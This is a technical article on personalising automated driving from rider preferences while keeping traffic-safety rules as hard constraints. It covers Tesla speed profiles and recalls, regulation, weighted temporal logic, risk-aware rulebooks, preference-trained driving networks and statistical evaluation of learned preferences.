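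Owners could previously set how far above the speed limit the car might go. TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving'* reports that fixed profiles have replaced that setting, and it mentions keeping up with traffic as a motive for speeding. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* dates the setting's removal to July 2026. Drivers can therefore choose a general manner of driving, but no longer how far the car may exceed the limit.

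Choosing a profile has the same fault as a single score for aggressiveness. A driver who wants prompt lane changes within the speed limit has no suitable profile. Tesla also can't tell from the choice of Mad Max whether the driver wants to match fast traffic, save time on an empty road, or get out from behind lorries sooner. The driver's answers to the two motorway questions would reveal more about their attitude to speeding than their choice of profile does.

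Tests and complaints suggest that the problem extends beyond motorways. In September, Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*, reported that a Belgian road-safety group found the system exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it tested around Brussels and tried to pass cyclists where this was illegal. In November, Woodard (2026), in *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, reported a study in which the system sped, overtook bicycles and misread road signs. The findings overlap enough that both reports may describe the same tests, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. A car that misreads a speed-limit sign can exceed the limit whichever profile is selected.

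Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports that the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a large investigation into Tesla's self-driving technology in October 2025. The investigation concerns reports of traffic violations, such as driving through red lights. NHTSA said that month that it was asking Tesla for information about Mad Max.

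A year later, NHTSA was reviewing a petition claiming that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 12 October 2026). The agency put the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles. Reviewing the petition doesn't mean that the agency accepts the claim. But if the claim is right, the fault is more serious than it would be in a supervised car, because a taxi passenger isn't there to correct the speed.

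### Who answers for the violation

In August 2026, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone, and the driver blamed Full Self-Driving. According to SlashGear, the police replied that drivers remain legally responsible whatever assistance they use. Choosing a fast profile does not permit the driver to speed, even though the manufacturer offers that profile.

Different rules apply when the car counts as driving itself. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The Act defines travelling legally as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. That definition allows an occasional violation, but it would be hard to reconcile with a setting designed to exceed the speed limit.

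While an authorised system is driving, the person in the driving seat cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives. The company behind the authorisation is accountable to the regulator, which can impose penalties. On journeys without a responsible person on board, a licensed operator also has duties. The government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

UN Regulation No. 157, which many countries in Europe and elsewhere apply, covers systems that drive a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. While active, these systems must follow the traffic rules of the country they are in. A rider in Britain or under the UN rules can therefore reasonably expect to choose the following distance, the smoothness of the ride, or how readily the car overtakes, within what the authorities approve, but has no right under either text to choose 118 in a 110 zone.

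Blame also depends on who chose the speed. In June 2026, a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. US investigators reported in their preliminary findings that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator fully, and that the car was going more than 70 mph. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter, and the woman's family sued both him and Tesla. A company that offers speed profiles needs to record the profile, the speed limit the car detected and any action the driver took, so that it can tell a software fault from a driver's choice.

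### Arguments for and against allowing some violations

Hazard avoidance is the strongest case for letting a car break a rule. A car that hit the fallen scooter rider to stay in its lane would be obeying the less important rule. Traffic law often includes exceptions for such cases. Britain's Highway Code, for example, allows drivers to cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if the way is clear. Engineers can resolve some apparent conflicts by including the exception in the rule, which is better than teaching the car that solid lines are optional.

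The argument from traffic flow is that a car at 110 among cars at 118 forces others to brake or overtake, which creates risks that matching their speed would avoid. But motorways already carry much slower lorries, and a car at 110 can use the slow lane. A large fleet of automated cars that matched the traffic would also help keep it above the limit, whereas a large fleet at 110 might slow it down. The argument is stronger where slowing suddenly would surprise the driver behind, but the car can slow gradually there.

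Saving time is the weakest reason for speeding. Driving at 118 km/h instead of 110 saves 22 seconds over 10 km. The rider gets all of that benefit, but shares the risk with people outside the car, who were never asked what they prefer. The risk also depends on where the car speeds. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so an extra 8 km/h adds about 15% at 110 km/h but 60% at 30 km/h, a speed at which the car could be passing a school. A single weight for each second over the limit, learned from motorway clips, would count both cases equally.

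The company can still learn from a rider who picks 118 in traffic. It can follow up by asking them to compare two rides that keep to the limit. In the first, the car is in the middle lane, with faster cars passing on one side and lorries on the other. In the second, it is in the slow lane behind a coach doing 100. If the rider picks the second, they probably disliked being overtaken more than they wanted speed, and the car can accommodate that without breaking the law.

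## Keeping learned preferences inside safety rules

The planner will choose an illegal ride if it scores higher, even when a legal ride would satisfy the rider. Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at an empty junction. Rolling through saves 3 seconds, the rider's weights give 1 point for each second saved, and the engineers subtract 2 points for failing to stop. Rolling through scores 1 point more, so the car doesn't stop.

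Raising the penalty to 5 points makes this rider's car stop, but the car would still roll for anyone who values a second at more than 1.67 points. A fixed penalty can also make a car break the law just because its rider answered carefully, since learned weights come out larger for riders who answer more reliably. If a careless rider gets 1 point per second and a careful one with the same taste gets 2, rolling is worth 3 points to the first and 6 to the second, so only the first rider's car stops.

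A hard constraint is a requirement that every permitted trajectory must meet, whatever the rider prefers. The planner discards the rolling stop before it compares any scores, and then picks the best of what is left:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi \,\in\, \text{permitted}} R(\xi)$$

The rider could value a second at 1,000 points and the car would still stop.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), in October 2020 Tesla began letting drivers who were testing its Full Self-Driving software turn on rolling stops in their profile settings. The car could then pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), but only if visibility was sufficient, it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists, and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla knew of no collisions, and Elon Musk said there were "no safety issues" (Claims Journal, 2022).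 After two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla agreed in January 2022 to disable the function in a recall covering 53,822 vehicles. The software treated its own conditions as hard constraints, but those conditions did not include the full stop that the law requires.

### Giving a rule a margin

A filter that only passes or fails trajectories can't distinguish a car that stops half a metre before the line from one that stops a centimetre before it. Signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about quantities that change over time, gives each rule a margin. The margin (the technical term is robustness) is positive when the trajectory meets the rule and negative when it breaks it. A few operations combine simple conditions into longer rules:

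- "Always" takes the smallest margin at any moment, and "eventually" takes the largest.
- "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Until" requires one condition to hold up to a moment when another does.

Take the rule "always stay at least 2 metres from the pedestrian". If the distance is 6 metres, then 3.5, 2.4 and 5, the smallest excess over 2 metres is 0.4, so the margin is 0.4. The rule "stop before the line, then go" becomes

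$$(\text{behind the line})\;\;\mathcal{U}\;\;(\text{stopped})$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ stands for "until". A car that halts 0.3 metres before the line has a margin of 0.3, and one that halts 0.1 metres past it has a margin of −0.1. The rule requires nothing after the stop, so the car may then drive on.

The condition "stopped" needs special treatment because the logic expresses a speed of zero as two conditions, $v \ge 0$ and $-v \ge 0$, and the smaller of $v$ and $-v$ is never above zero. Even a perfect stop would get a margin of 0, so all the legal rides would tie. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2024) solves this by making "stopped" a yes-or-no condition, worth plus infinity when the car is stationary and minus infinity when it is moving. A car that rolls through therefore gets a margin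 of minus infinity. Once a car has stopped, the condition no longer affects the margin, which then depends on where the car stopped.

### Weights that can't excuse a violation

Karagulle and colleagues learn a rider's preferences with a weighted version of this logic. If a trajectory has to meet two rules, with margins $r_1$ and $r_2$, its score is

$$\min(w_1 r_1,\; w_2 r_2)$$

and both weights must be positive. The table applies the formula to three invented rides. The first weight applies to the pedestrian rule and the second to the stop line.

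| Ride | Pedestrian margin (m) | Stop-line margin (m) | Score with weights 1 and 0.1 | Score with weights 0.1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.01 | **0.04** |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | **0.03** | 0.02 |

Ride A stops 10 centimetres past the line. It scores min(0.4, −0.01) = −0.01 with the first set of weights and min(0.04, −0.1) = −0.1 with the second, so it ranks last both times. Rides B and C satisfy both rules, and which one ranks higher depends on the weights.

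Ride A's score stays negative whatever positive weights are chosen. Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, and taking the smaller or larger of two numbers only selects one of them. The weighted score therefore has the same sign as the unweighted margin, however long the formula. Adding the weighted margins would not guarantee this. With weights of 1 and 0.1, ride A would get 0.4 − 0.01 = 0.39 and ride C would get 0.2 + 0.03 = 0.23, so the illegal ride would score higher than the legal one.

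The weights are harder to interpret than those in a weighted sum. Only the smallest product counts in an "and", so reducing a rule's weight makes that rule more likely to decide the score. With weights of 1 and 0.1, the stop line determines the order of B and C although it has the smaller weight. "Always" and "eventually" can also have a separate weight for each moment, which lets the program learn that someone cares more about the start of an approach than the end.

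The program searches for weights that give the chosen ride the higher score in as many pairs as possible. The simplest version tries 1,000 random sets of weights between 0 and 1 and keeps the best.

### The pilot with a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing

Karagulle and colleagues ran a pilot with eight participants in each of two scenarios. In one, the car stopped at a stop sign, and in the other it approached a crossing with a pedestrian on it. Each participant compared 50 pairs of legal simulated rides. The researchers fitted the weights to 35 answers and predicted the other 15, repeating this with ten random splits.

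The researchers compared their method with a logistic model and a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between two classes. Both used the unweighted margin and features that summarise how fast the recorded signals fluctuate. To test safety, the researchers simulated 100 rides that broke the stop-sign rule, paired them with legal ones, and checked which ride each method ranked higher after learning from one participant.

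| Method | Answers predicted, stop sign | Answers predicted, pedestrian | Legal ride ranked higher, trained on legal rides only | Legal ride ranked higher, violations added to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted logic, random search | 77.0% | 91.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic model | 75.7% | 88.4% | 40% | 87% |
| Support vector machine | 76.7% | 88.7% | 31% | 100% |

The methods' accuracy in predicting people's answers differs by at most three percentage points, which is too little to rank them with eight people per scenario. But building in the safety rules didn't make the predictions noticeably worse.

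The 100% safety scores follow from the definition of the weighted score, so they would be the same for any participant. The failures of the other two methods are more informative. After learning only from legal rides, both ranked the illegal ride higher more often than not. A company that shows riders only legal options therefore can't assume that the learned function will rank illegal ones low. Adding violations to the training data helped a lot, but didn't guarantee low rankings for violations unlike those in the data.

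The pilot did not test an obvious alternative, a logistic model with a filter that removes illegal rides first. It would also score 100%, and engineers could still read its weights as trade-offs. The advantage of the weighted logic is that one formula contains both the rules and the preferences. But a rider's taste can affect the score only through the margins of the written rules, so a preference for smooth braking needs a rule about braking.

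### Fewer questions, with the rules still in place

Fifty pairs could overwhelm participants, so Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues chose questions by information gain in the next study, *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). They replaced the reward in the logistic formula with the weighted score. They also added comfort rules that any reasonable ride meets, because the margins by which rides meet them give the program more ways to represent taste.

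Eleven people sat in a driving simulator with its motion switched off and answered up to 12 questions about a pedestrian crossing and up to 12 about overtaking. Professional racing drivers had recorded 17 rides for each scenario, all of which followed the rules. The learned weights matched 94% of the answers used for learning. In three further questions per scenario, participants compared their predicted favourite with the lowest-ranked ride, the middle-ranked ride and a random one. They chose the predicted favourite 79% of the time, or 86% when the program's confidence in its weights was at least 99%.

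That result is encouraging for a dozen questions, but there were only three test questions, and a favourite should easily beat the lowest-ranked ride. The study also measured choices between recorded rides, and nobody rode in a car whose planner used the learned formula.

### What the 2025 version adds

Random search may miss the best weights. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, turn the search into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of problem for which solvers can prove that they have found the best answer. The obstacle is that the formula multiplies weights together when one operation sits inside another. They remove it in two steps:

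1. They delete every part of the calculation whose margin has the opposite sign to the final result. Such a part can never decide the result, whatever its weight.
2. They take logarithms of what is left, which turns each product into a sum. In a legal ride, for example, $w \times 0.4$ becomes $\log w + \log 0.4$. The first step is necessary because negative numbers have no logarithm, and for an illegal ride they use the sizes of the margins and reverse the comparisons.

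The method also accepts rankings, which it breaks into pairs, so a ranking of 20 items gives 190 comparisons. Demonstrations are the third kind of evidence, and the program looks for weights that give them high scores. Raising a weight can never lower a legal ride's score, so without a penalty on large weights, the program could set every weight to its maximum and learn nothing about the driver.

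The researchers tested comparisons on a simulated robot that had to visit certain areas and avoid another. Reversing one of five preferences changed the route the planner produced. They tested rankings on Formula 1 results from Monza, using three past races to learn a formula for predicting the 2025 finishing order. Among cars that finished, the new method ordered 92.9% of pairs correctly in the past races, against an average of 86.7% for random search, but it did slightly worse than random search in the 2025 race, at 81.7% against 82.5%. When they included cars that dropped out, it did better in the 2025 race too, at 85.3% against 78.8%. With lap times left out of the formula, however, its accuracy fell from 90.2% in the past races to 64.7% in 2025.

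Fitting past answers as closely as possible doesn't reliably improve predictions, and this problem would be worse with a dozen answers from one inconsistent rider. The solver had a four-hour limit, so the Formula 1 weights may not be the best possible. The research didn't study road driving or test demonstrations. For a car, the 2024 version, which gives each answer a probability, seems the safer choice until someone compares the two versions with real riders.

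### When the car doesn't know what a pedestrian will do

Computing any of these margins requires knowing the whole trajectory and everyone else's movements. But a planner has to choose before it is clear whether a pedestrian will step into the road, and its choice may affect what the pedestrian does. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) extends rulebooks, which have fixed priorities, to this situation.

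In the paper's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. There is a 98% chance that they stay there whatever the car does. The remaining 2% is a 0.1% chance that someone steps out regardless, a 0.9% chance that someone crosses if the car slows at all, and a 1% chance that someone crosses only if it brakes harder than 3 m/s². The collision rule ranks highest, and its violation score is the square of the impact speed in m/s. Lane keeping comes next, followed by traffic flow and passenger comfort, which are not ranked against each other.

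| What the car does | Chance of a pedestrian in the road | Impact speed (km/h) | Average collision score | Worst collision score | Other rules violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.1% | 54 | 0.225 | 225 | None |
| Slows at 1 m/s² | 1% | 48 | 1.75 | 175 | Traffic flow, slightly |
| Brakes to a halt at 4.5 m/s² | 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Keeps its speed and moves 1 m sideways | 0.1% | No collision | 0 | 0 | Lane keeping |

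Slowing gently looks cautious, but its average collision score is nearly eight times that of keeping speed, because pedestrians may think the car is giving way. Its worst case is nevertheless milder. Which of the two is riskier depends on how the engineers measure risk, so each rule in a risk-aware rulebook has a risk measure $\rho$ and a threshold $\gamma$. A trajectory $\tau$ violates the rule by

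$$\max\{\rho(\tau) - \gamma,\; 0\}$$

If the rulebook allows a collision probability of up to 0.1%, keeping speed is best, because it violates nothing else. If the probability must be lower, the car has to move over, or stop if the lane rule allows less than a metre of deviation. If the rulebook is based only on the worst case and allows a score of 175 but not 225, slowing gently is best, unless the lane rule allows the sideways move.

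The threshold also lets a rider's preferences influence the choice of trajectory. All trajectories with risk below it count as equally good on that rule, so the planner can choose between them by comfort or speed. Without a threshold, the planner would give up any amount of comfort for a tiny reduction in collision risk. But pedestrians bear most of the risk, so the threshold shouldn't come from the rider's answers. Wongpiromsarn suggests that designers could start from a regulator's rulebook and add a risk measure to each rule.

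The probabilities are illustrative, and small changes to the example reverse its conclusions. Braking at 4.5 m/s² from 15 m/s takes exactly 25 metres, which leaves no room for delay. If the brakes take effect half a second late, the car covers 7.5 metres first and reaches the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. The average collision score for braking then rises from 0 to 1.35, six times the score for keeping speed. A real car would react once it saw someone step out, but the example keeps each trajectory fixed. The sideways move avoids a collision only if the space the car moves into is empty. The example was inspired by an incident in Romania, where a Tesla swerved round a person who had fallen onto the road and hit an oncoming car.

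### What the guarantee doesn't cover

A proof that no weights can offset a violation applies only to the rules someone wrote down. The stop-sign formula in the 2024 pilot covers only the car's position and speed, so a ride that stops correctly but cuts off a cyclist gets a positive score. Riders' answers are unlikely to reveal the missing rule if the hazard is too rare to appear in the questions.

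The guarantee also covers only the sign of the margin, not its size. Suppose ride D stops 5 centimetres before the line and exceeds the minimum pedestrian distance by 3 metres, while ride E stops 50 centimetres before the line and exceeds the minimum by 2 metres. With weights of 1 for the line and 0.01 for the pedestrian, D scores 0.03 and E scores 0.02, so the car chooses D and stops 5 centimetres from the line. If its estimate of its own position is wrong by 20 centimetres, it may stop over the line while the program reports a legal stop. In the simulator study, one participant's fourth-favourite ride broke the rules after Karagulle and colleagues added slight noise to the recorded signals. The scoring formula correctly ranked the noisy version last, but in a real car the score reflects such an error only if the sensors detect it. Engineers should therefore write the buffer into the rule,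 for example by requiring the car to stop at least half a metre before the line.

Sensors can also miss what should trigger a rule. If a branch hides the stop sign, the software has no line to stop at, so every trajectory satisfies the rule. A rule also has no effect unless the car carries it out. A year after the recall that removed the rolling-stop option, Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles, and the examples of unsafe behaviour again included not coming to a complete stop, Fortune (2023) reported.

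### When a rider keeps choosing forbidden rides

If every question shows two legal rides, a rider can't choose a forbidden one. But some sessions will include violations, either because engineers want to understand a rider's motives or because the rule checker missed one. Suppose the rider picks the rolling stop over the full stop five times. No weights in the weighted logic can reproduce those answers, so Karagulle and colleagues' program fits as many of the other answers as it can. A logistic model has no such limit and would raise the weight on time until the rolling stop scored higher. Even with a filter blocking illegal maneuvers, the inflated weight would affect legal choices, and the car might follow too closely or overtake too readily.

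Engineers should store these five answers but leave them out when fitting the preference model, and ask new questions to find a legal way to give the rider what they want. Someone who picks the rolling stop may dislike the slow approach, the pause at the line or the slow start afterwards. Braking to a halt from 50 km/h takes about 4.6 seconds longer than driving on if the car brakes at 1.5 m/s², and 2.8 seconds longer at 2.5 m/s². Braking more firmly and pausing for one second less would together recover almost all of the 3 seconds that the rolling stop saves. The program can ask the rider to compare this brisk stop with a gentle one. If they pick the gentle one, they probably didn't choose the rolling stop to save time.

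If the rider still wants the rolling stop, the company should tell them plainly that the car won't do it. Silently ignoring their answers would make the rider think the system had failed to learn.

### Recognising rules that are too strict

A single rider who keeps choosing a forbidden ride has an unusual preference or a motive nobody has identified yet. If most riders reject the legal option in the same scene, engineers should check whether the rule omits an exception the law allows, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked van.

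Rules that are too strict also affect the planner's output. The car waits where other drivers proceed safely, or the filter rejects every candidate trajectory. Riders with very different weights get the same ride because only one option is left, and supervising drivers keep taking over at the same place. To find the cause, engineers can replay recorded scenes with one rule removed at a time and count how often a permitted trajectory appears. They also need a fallback for scenes where no trajectory meets every rule, such as choosing the one with the least serious violation under the rulebook.

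The rule "always stay at least 2 metres from a pedestrian" is a likely cause of problems. On a narrow street where people walk 1.5 metres from the car's path, it blocks the car even at walking pace, yet on a wide road it lets the car pass a pedestrian at 80 km/h with a gap of only 2.1 metres. Helou and colleagues concluded that a better rule would require more space at higher speeds. Engineers should make such a change for every car after a safety review, and never just in one rider's settings.

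## Putting the preference into the car and testing it

After the safety rules remove every forbidden trajectory, the car can use the rider's preferences to choose among the rest. How engineers put those preferences into the car depends on its software. Some planners score candidate trajectories with a formula, so engineers can put the learned weights into it. Other cars use a neural network that turns camera images into a trajectory. That network contains no number for headway that engineers could find and change, so they have to train it on preferences or give it the rider's style as an extra input.

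### Weights in the planner's formula

The planner's formula rarely has the same terms as the questions. *PlannerForge* (2026), which describes a tool for testing planners, lists thirteen weights for one planner, including acceleration, jerk, path length, and distance to obstacles. A second planner has only seven. The weights from the lorry example would therefore need some translation:

1. Match each feature to a term in the formula, and add a term where none exists.
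2. Convert the units. One point per km/h becomes 3.6 points per metre per second.
3. Reverse the signs if the planner looks for the lowest cost instead of the highest score.
4. Bring the rider's weights to a standard overall size, so that a consistent rider's larger weights don't swamp terms that no question covered, such as path length.

Correctly translated weights can still fail if the planner plans over a shorter period than the clips covered. Suppose it plans five seconds ahead. In that time, the wide-gap overtake raises the average speed by only 3 km/h but cuts the smallest gap from 45 metres to 35. With the moderate rider's weights, the overtake gains 3 points for speed and loses 5 for the gap, so the planner waits. The same thing happens every time it replans, so the car stays behind the lorry, even though the overtake scores 10 points higher for this rider over half a minute. The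 planner needs to plan further ahead or give credit for ending up in a good position.

*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) reports a related problem with small vehicles that travel in pairs. The researchers fitted weights to 900 samples of human driving, each from a single instant. The fitted weights didn't account for effects that build up over a run, such as the two vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place, so the researchers changed several of them before the planner used them. They also drew a quarter of the samples from very slow driving, because the drivers had nearly always been cruising and the formula would otherwise have had no penalty for standing still.

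Engineers shouldn't treat the installed weights as a description of the rider. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, one simulated passenger's mood depended only on speed, but the program still assigned up to 13% of the weight to acceleration and motion sickness. The researchers warn against reading another passenger's weights as his true priorities, partly because acceleration also affects motion sickness. A company that changes its planner should refit the weights to the rider's stored answers.

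### Training a network on pairs of rides

A network that drives from camera images learns mainly by imitating recorded drivers. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this isn't enough, because two trajectories can be equally close to the recorded one even though one brakes hard and the other is smooth. Further training on preferences can teach the network the difference.

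The usual method for pairs, direct preference optimisation, applies the logistic response model to the network itself. A ride's score is now the amount by which training has raised the network's probability of driving it:

$$s(A) = k\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities before and after training, and $k$ controls the strength of the update. Suppose the network has a 20% chance of driving a gentle ride and a 40% chance of driving a brisk one, and the rider picks the gentle one. Before training, both scores are zero, so the model gives the rider's choice a 50% chance. If training moves both probabilities to 30% and $k$ is 1, the scores become 0.41 and −0.29, and the chance of that choice rises to 67%.

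A network with billions of adjustable numbers can fit one rider's 20 answers in countless ways, most of them unrelated to the rider's taste. It is more practical to train one network on many people's driving and add an input that sets the driving style.

### A slider for aggressiveness

In STAGE, Liu and colleagues use a single number as that input. They asked people to drive in deliberately different styles using a simulator's steering wheel. They then used a scoring rule to label which of two recorded moments was more aggressive. The score rises with speed and throttle. If another vehicle is within 20 metres, the score also rises as that vehicle gets closer and as the car deviates further from its lane line.

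The network learned a continuous style value from these comparisons, again using the logistic formula. It also learned to imitate the recorded driving when given the situation and the style value. A separate set of numbers represented variation unrelated to style, such as small steering adjustments on a roundabout. A person sets the style with a slider that runs from −1 (cautious) to 1 (aggressive).

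Every label came from the rule rather than from a rider. The rule is obviously flawed because it gives a car a higher score for being close to another vehicle, even if the other driver has just cut in.

In 20 random simulated scenarios, STAGE safely completed 92.1% of the distance on average, compared with 83.4% for a similar network without a style value. The results varied so much between scenarios (standard deviations of 20 and 15 points) that this gap could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues also tested whether the car could reproduce a person's style, but they measured both the person's driving and STAGE's with the same learned scale. The test therefore shows that the slider controls what the scale measures, but not that the scale matches how anyone experiences a ride.

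They acknowledge that one setting can feel different from road to road. The same value might mean full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at a junction, so a driver might have to keep adjusting it. People may also be unable to use such a fine scale. *StyleDrive* (2025), which labels recordings with rules and a vision-language model (a network trained on images and text), uses three levels of style because finer ones often overlapped or became ambiguous.

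Comparison queries could still find a rider's setting. The program would show the same situation at settings of −0.5 and 0.5, then halve the remaining range according to the answer. If the rider makes no mistakes and likes settings less the further they are from a favourite, four answers narrow the range from a width of 2 to 0.125. Real riders would make some mistakes, so the program would need to repeat questions. It should also ask separately about motorways and towns.

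*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that takes a list of preference weights as input and adjusts its driving when they change, without further training. A rider's learned weights might go into such a network much as they would into a planner's formula. So far, the network has driven only in simulation.

### A profile of the driver

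*Drive My Way* uses a personal profile instead of a slider. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual journeys, then drove 20 scenarios in a simulator. The researchers trained one network to turn each profile into a list of numbers and another to do the same for short recordings of driving. They trained the networks to produce similar lists for a profile and a recording from the same person, and different lists when the two came from different people. As a result, the list made from a profile carries information about how that person drives.

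They then fine-tuned a ready-made driving network that took the profile as an input. In each situation, the network produced four candidate adjustments to speed and steering, and each earned a reward for resembling what the driver had done. The training method compares each reward $r$ with the rest of its group:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{r - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

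Rewards of 6, 8, 8 and 10, for example, give advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes the last candidate more likely and the first less likely.

The researchers trained the profiles on 25 drivers and kept five others for testing. They reported detailed results for two drivers from each group, on 12 routes each. The car's driving fell into the right cluster of similar drivers on 11 routes for each of the two training drivers and on 10 for each of the two test drivers. With the multi-objective network, it did so on three to seven routes. Ten evaluators also compared the car's driving with each person's own recordings and gave average similarity ratings of 7.8 to 8.7 out of 10. The car imitated the drivers well, but these results don't show that anyone would choose to be driven that way, and the 2017 simulator study gives reason to doubt it.

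*Drive My Way* also responds to instructions such as "I'm in a rush". A large language model proposed how much weight to give safety, efficiency and comfort under each instruction, and experts reviewed the settings. Average speed was about 28 km/h under aggressive instructions and 22 km/h under conservative ones. The success rate on simulated routes was 67% under aggressive instructions and 72% under conservative ones.

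The drop matters because the instruction also changes the minimum time to collision that earns the safety reward. A passenger who is late for work can therefore reduce the safety margin. A company that used this method would need to make that threshold a hard constraint that the instruction cannot change.

### Training on human ratings

Fewer systems use people's judgements of trajectories. *VL-DPO* (2026) uses a vision-language model to guide training and human ratings to check the result. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) trains directly on human ratings.

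The ratings came from *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo dataset of rare situations such as animals on the road. In each situation, trained raters selected three five-second trajectories and scored them from 0 to 10. Each trajectory started with 10 points and lost 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. Raters could deduct more if several faults occurred together.

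Rowe and colleagues first trained their network to imitate 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of rare situations from Waymo's dataset. They then fine-tuned it on 479 rated situations, using the same group method as *Drive My Way*. This raised its score on Waymo's test from 7.91 to 7.99, the best result in the company's 2025 challenge. The gain may look small partly because there was little room for improvement. On another part of the dataset, the network scored 8.12 before fine-tuning, while the recorded expert driving scored 8.13.

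These ratings can't teach the network much about an individual's taste. The raters followed Waymo's guidelines, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, cautions that such labels depend on the instructions and on how the scene is presented. The scoring is also coarse. When the rated trajectory starts at 40 km/h or more, a new one gets its full score if it is no more than 4 metres ahead of or behind it after three seconds and 7.2 metres after five. A ride almost 5 km/h faster can therefore earn the same reward, so the reward can't train the network to choose between the two. The scoring is precise enough to teach a car to avoid a deer, but not to teach it whether a rider would rather travel at 40 km/h or 44.

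### Predicting answers kept out of the learning

The cheapest test of a rider's learned preferences uses pairs that engineers chose beforehand and kept out of the learning. Suppose the weights predict 16 of 20 such answers, or 80%. A standard 95% interval for the true accuracy, with $p$ for the observed share, $n$ for the number of answers and $z = 1.96$, is

$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

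With these numbers, the interval is (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or about 58% to 92%. The weights probably do better than guessing, but 20 answers are too few to tell a mediocre model from an excellent one. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 250 answers. A company can average over many riders to judge the method more precisely, but that average is weak evidence of how well the method works for one person.

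The rider's consistency limits how high the figure can go. If a rider picks their real favourite 82% of the time, 80% is close to the best possible.

The accuracy of the personal weights also needs to be compared with that of a simple model, such as the average rider's weights. Suppose the personal weights predict 16 of a rider's 20 answers and the average weights predict 13. If the two models disagree on five pairs, the personal weights are right on four of them. Coin tosses would do at least that well 19% of the time, so the result is little evidence that personalising helped.

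A crude rule can also score well. In the test data for *DriveCritic* (2025), always choosing the human driver's trajectory would be right 78% of the time. That trajectory was preferred in 608 of 663 pairs that traded lane position against progress, and in 304 of 503 pairs that differed only in progress.

Removing difficult pairs also makes accuracy look better. *DriveJudge* (2026) removed cases without a clear preference and tested on the remaining 862. This is reasonable for a general measure of driving quality, but a test of personal taste should keep the close calls, because they are where riders differ.

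### Measuring what the rider loses

A wrong prediction matters only if it leads to a worse ride. The loss is the score of the best available trajectory minus the score of the one the car picks, both calculated with the rider's true weights:

$$\text{loss} = R(\xi_{\text{best}}) - R(\xi_{\text{car}})$$

Suppose a cautious rider gets a car with the moderate weights from the lorry example. The car makes the wide-gap overtake. For this rider, that scores 5 points less than waiting, while the small-gap overtake would have scored 34 less. The moderate weights predict only one of the rider's three possible comparisons correctly, but the ride is nearly as good as the best one. The reverse happened with Tien and colleagues' reaching robot, which usually failed despite accurate predictions.

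Engineers can calculate the loss exactly for simulated riders because they know the true weights. With a real rider, they can show the planner's choice next to its strongest alternatives. If the rider prefers an alternative, the engineers can slow that alternative in small steps until the rider prefers the planner's choice. The total reduction in speed is the loss in km/h.

They should also check which trajectories the software can generate. Yang and colleagues point out that choosing the best of several candidates helps only if at least one of them is good. For example, changing the preference weights won't produce a smooth merge if the network never generates one.

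This test needs closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. Many published scores, including Poutine's, come from comparing a single plan with a recorded scene. Yang and colleagues treat such scores only as supporting evidence because they can't measure how small errors add up, as when a slight drift eventually takes the car off the road.

### Blind rides in the car

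After the car has passed its safety tests, the rider tries the learned style, the company's default and a random style from the permitted range, all on the same route with a safety driver at the controls. The order varies between riders, and neither the rider nor the person asking the questions knows which style is which. Comparing the learned style with the default shows whether personalising was worthwhile, and comparing it with the random style shows whether the rider likes this particular style or would have liked any change.

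One person's choice could easily be luck, so the company needs to test a group. If 18 of 24 riders prefer the learned style to the default, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time if riders had no preference.

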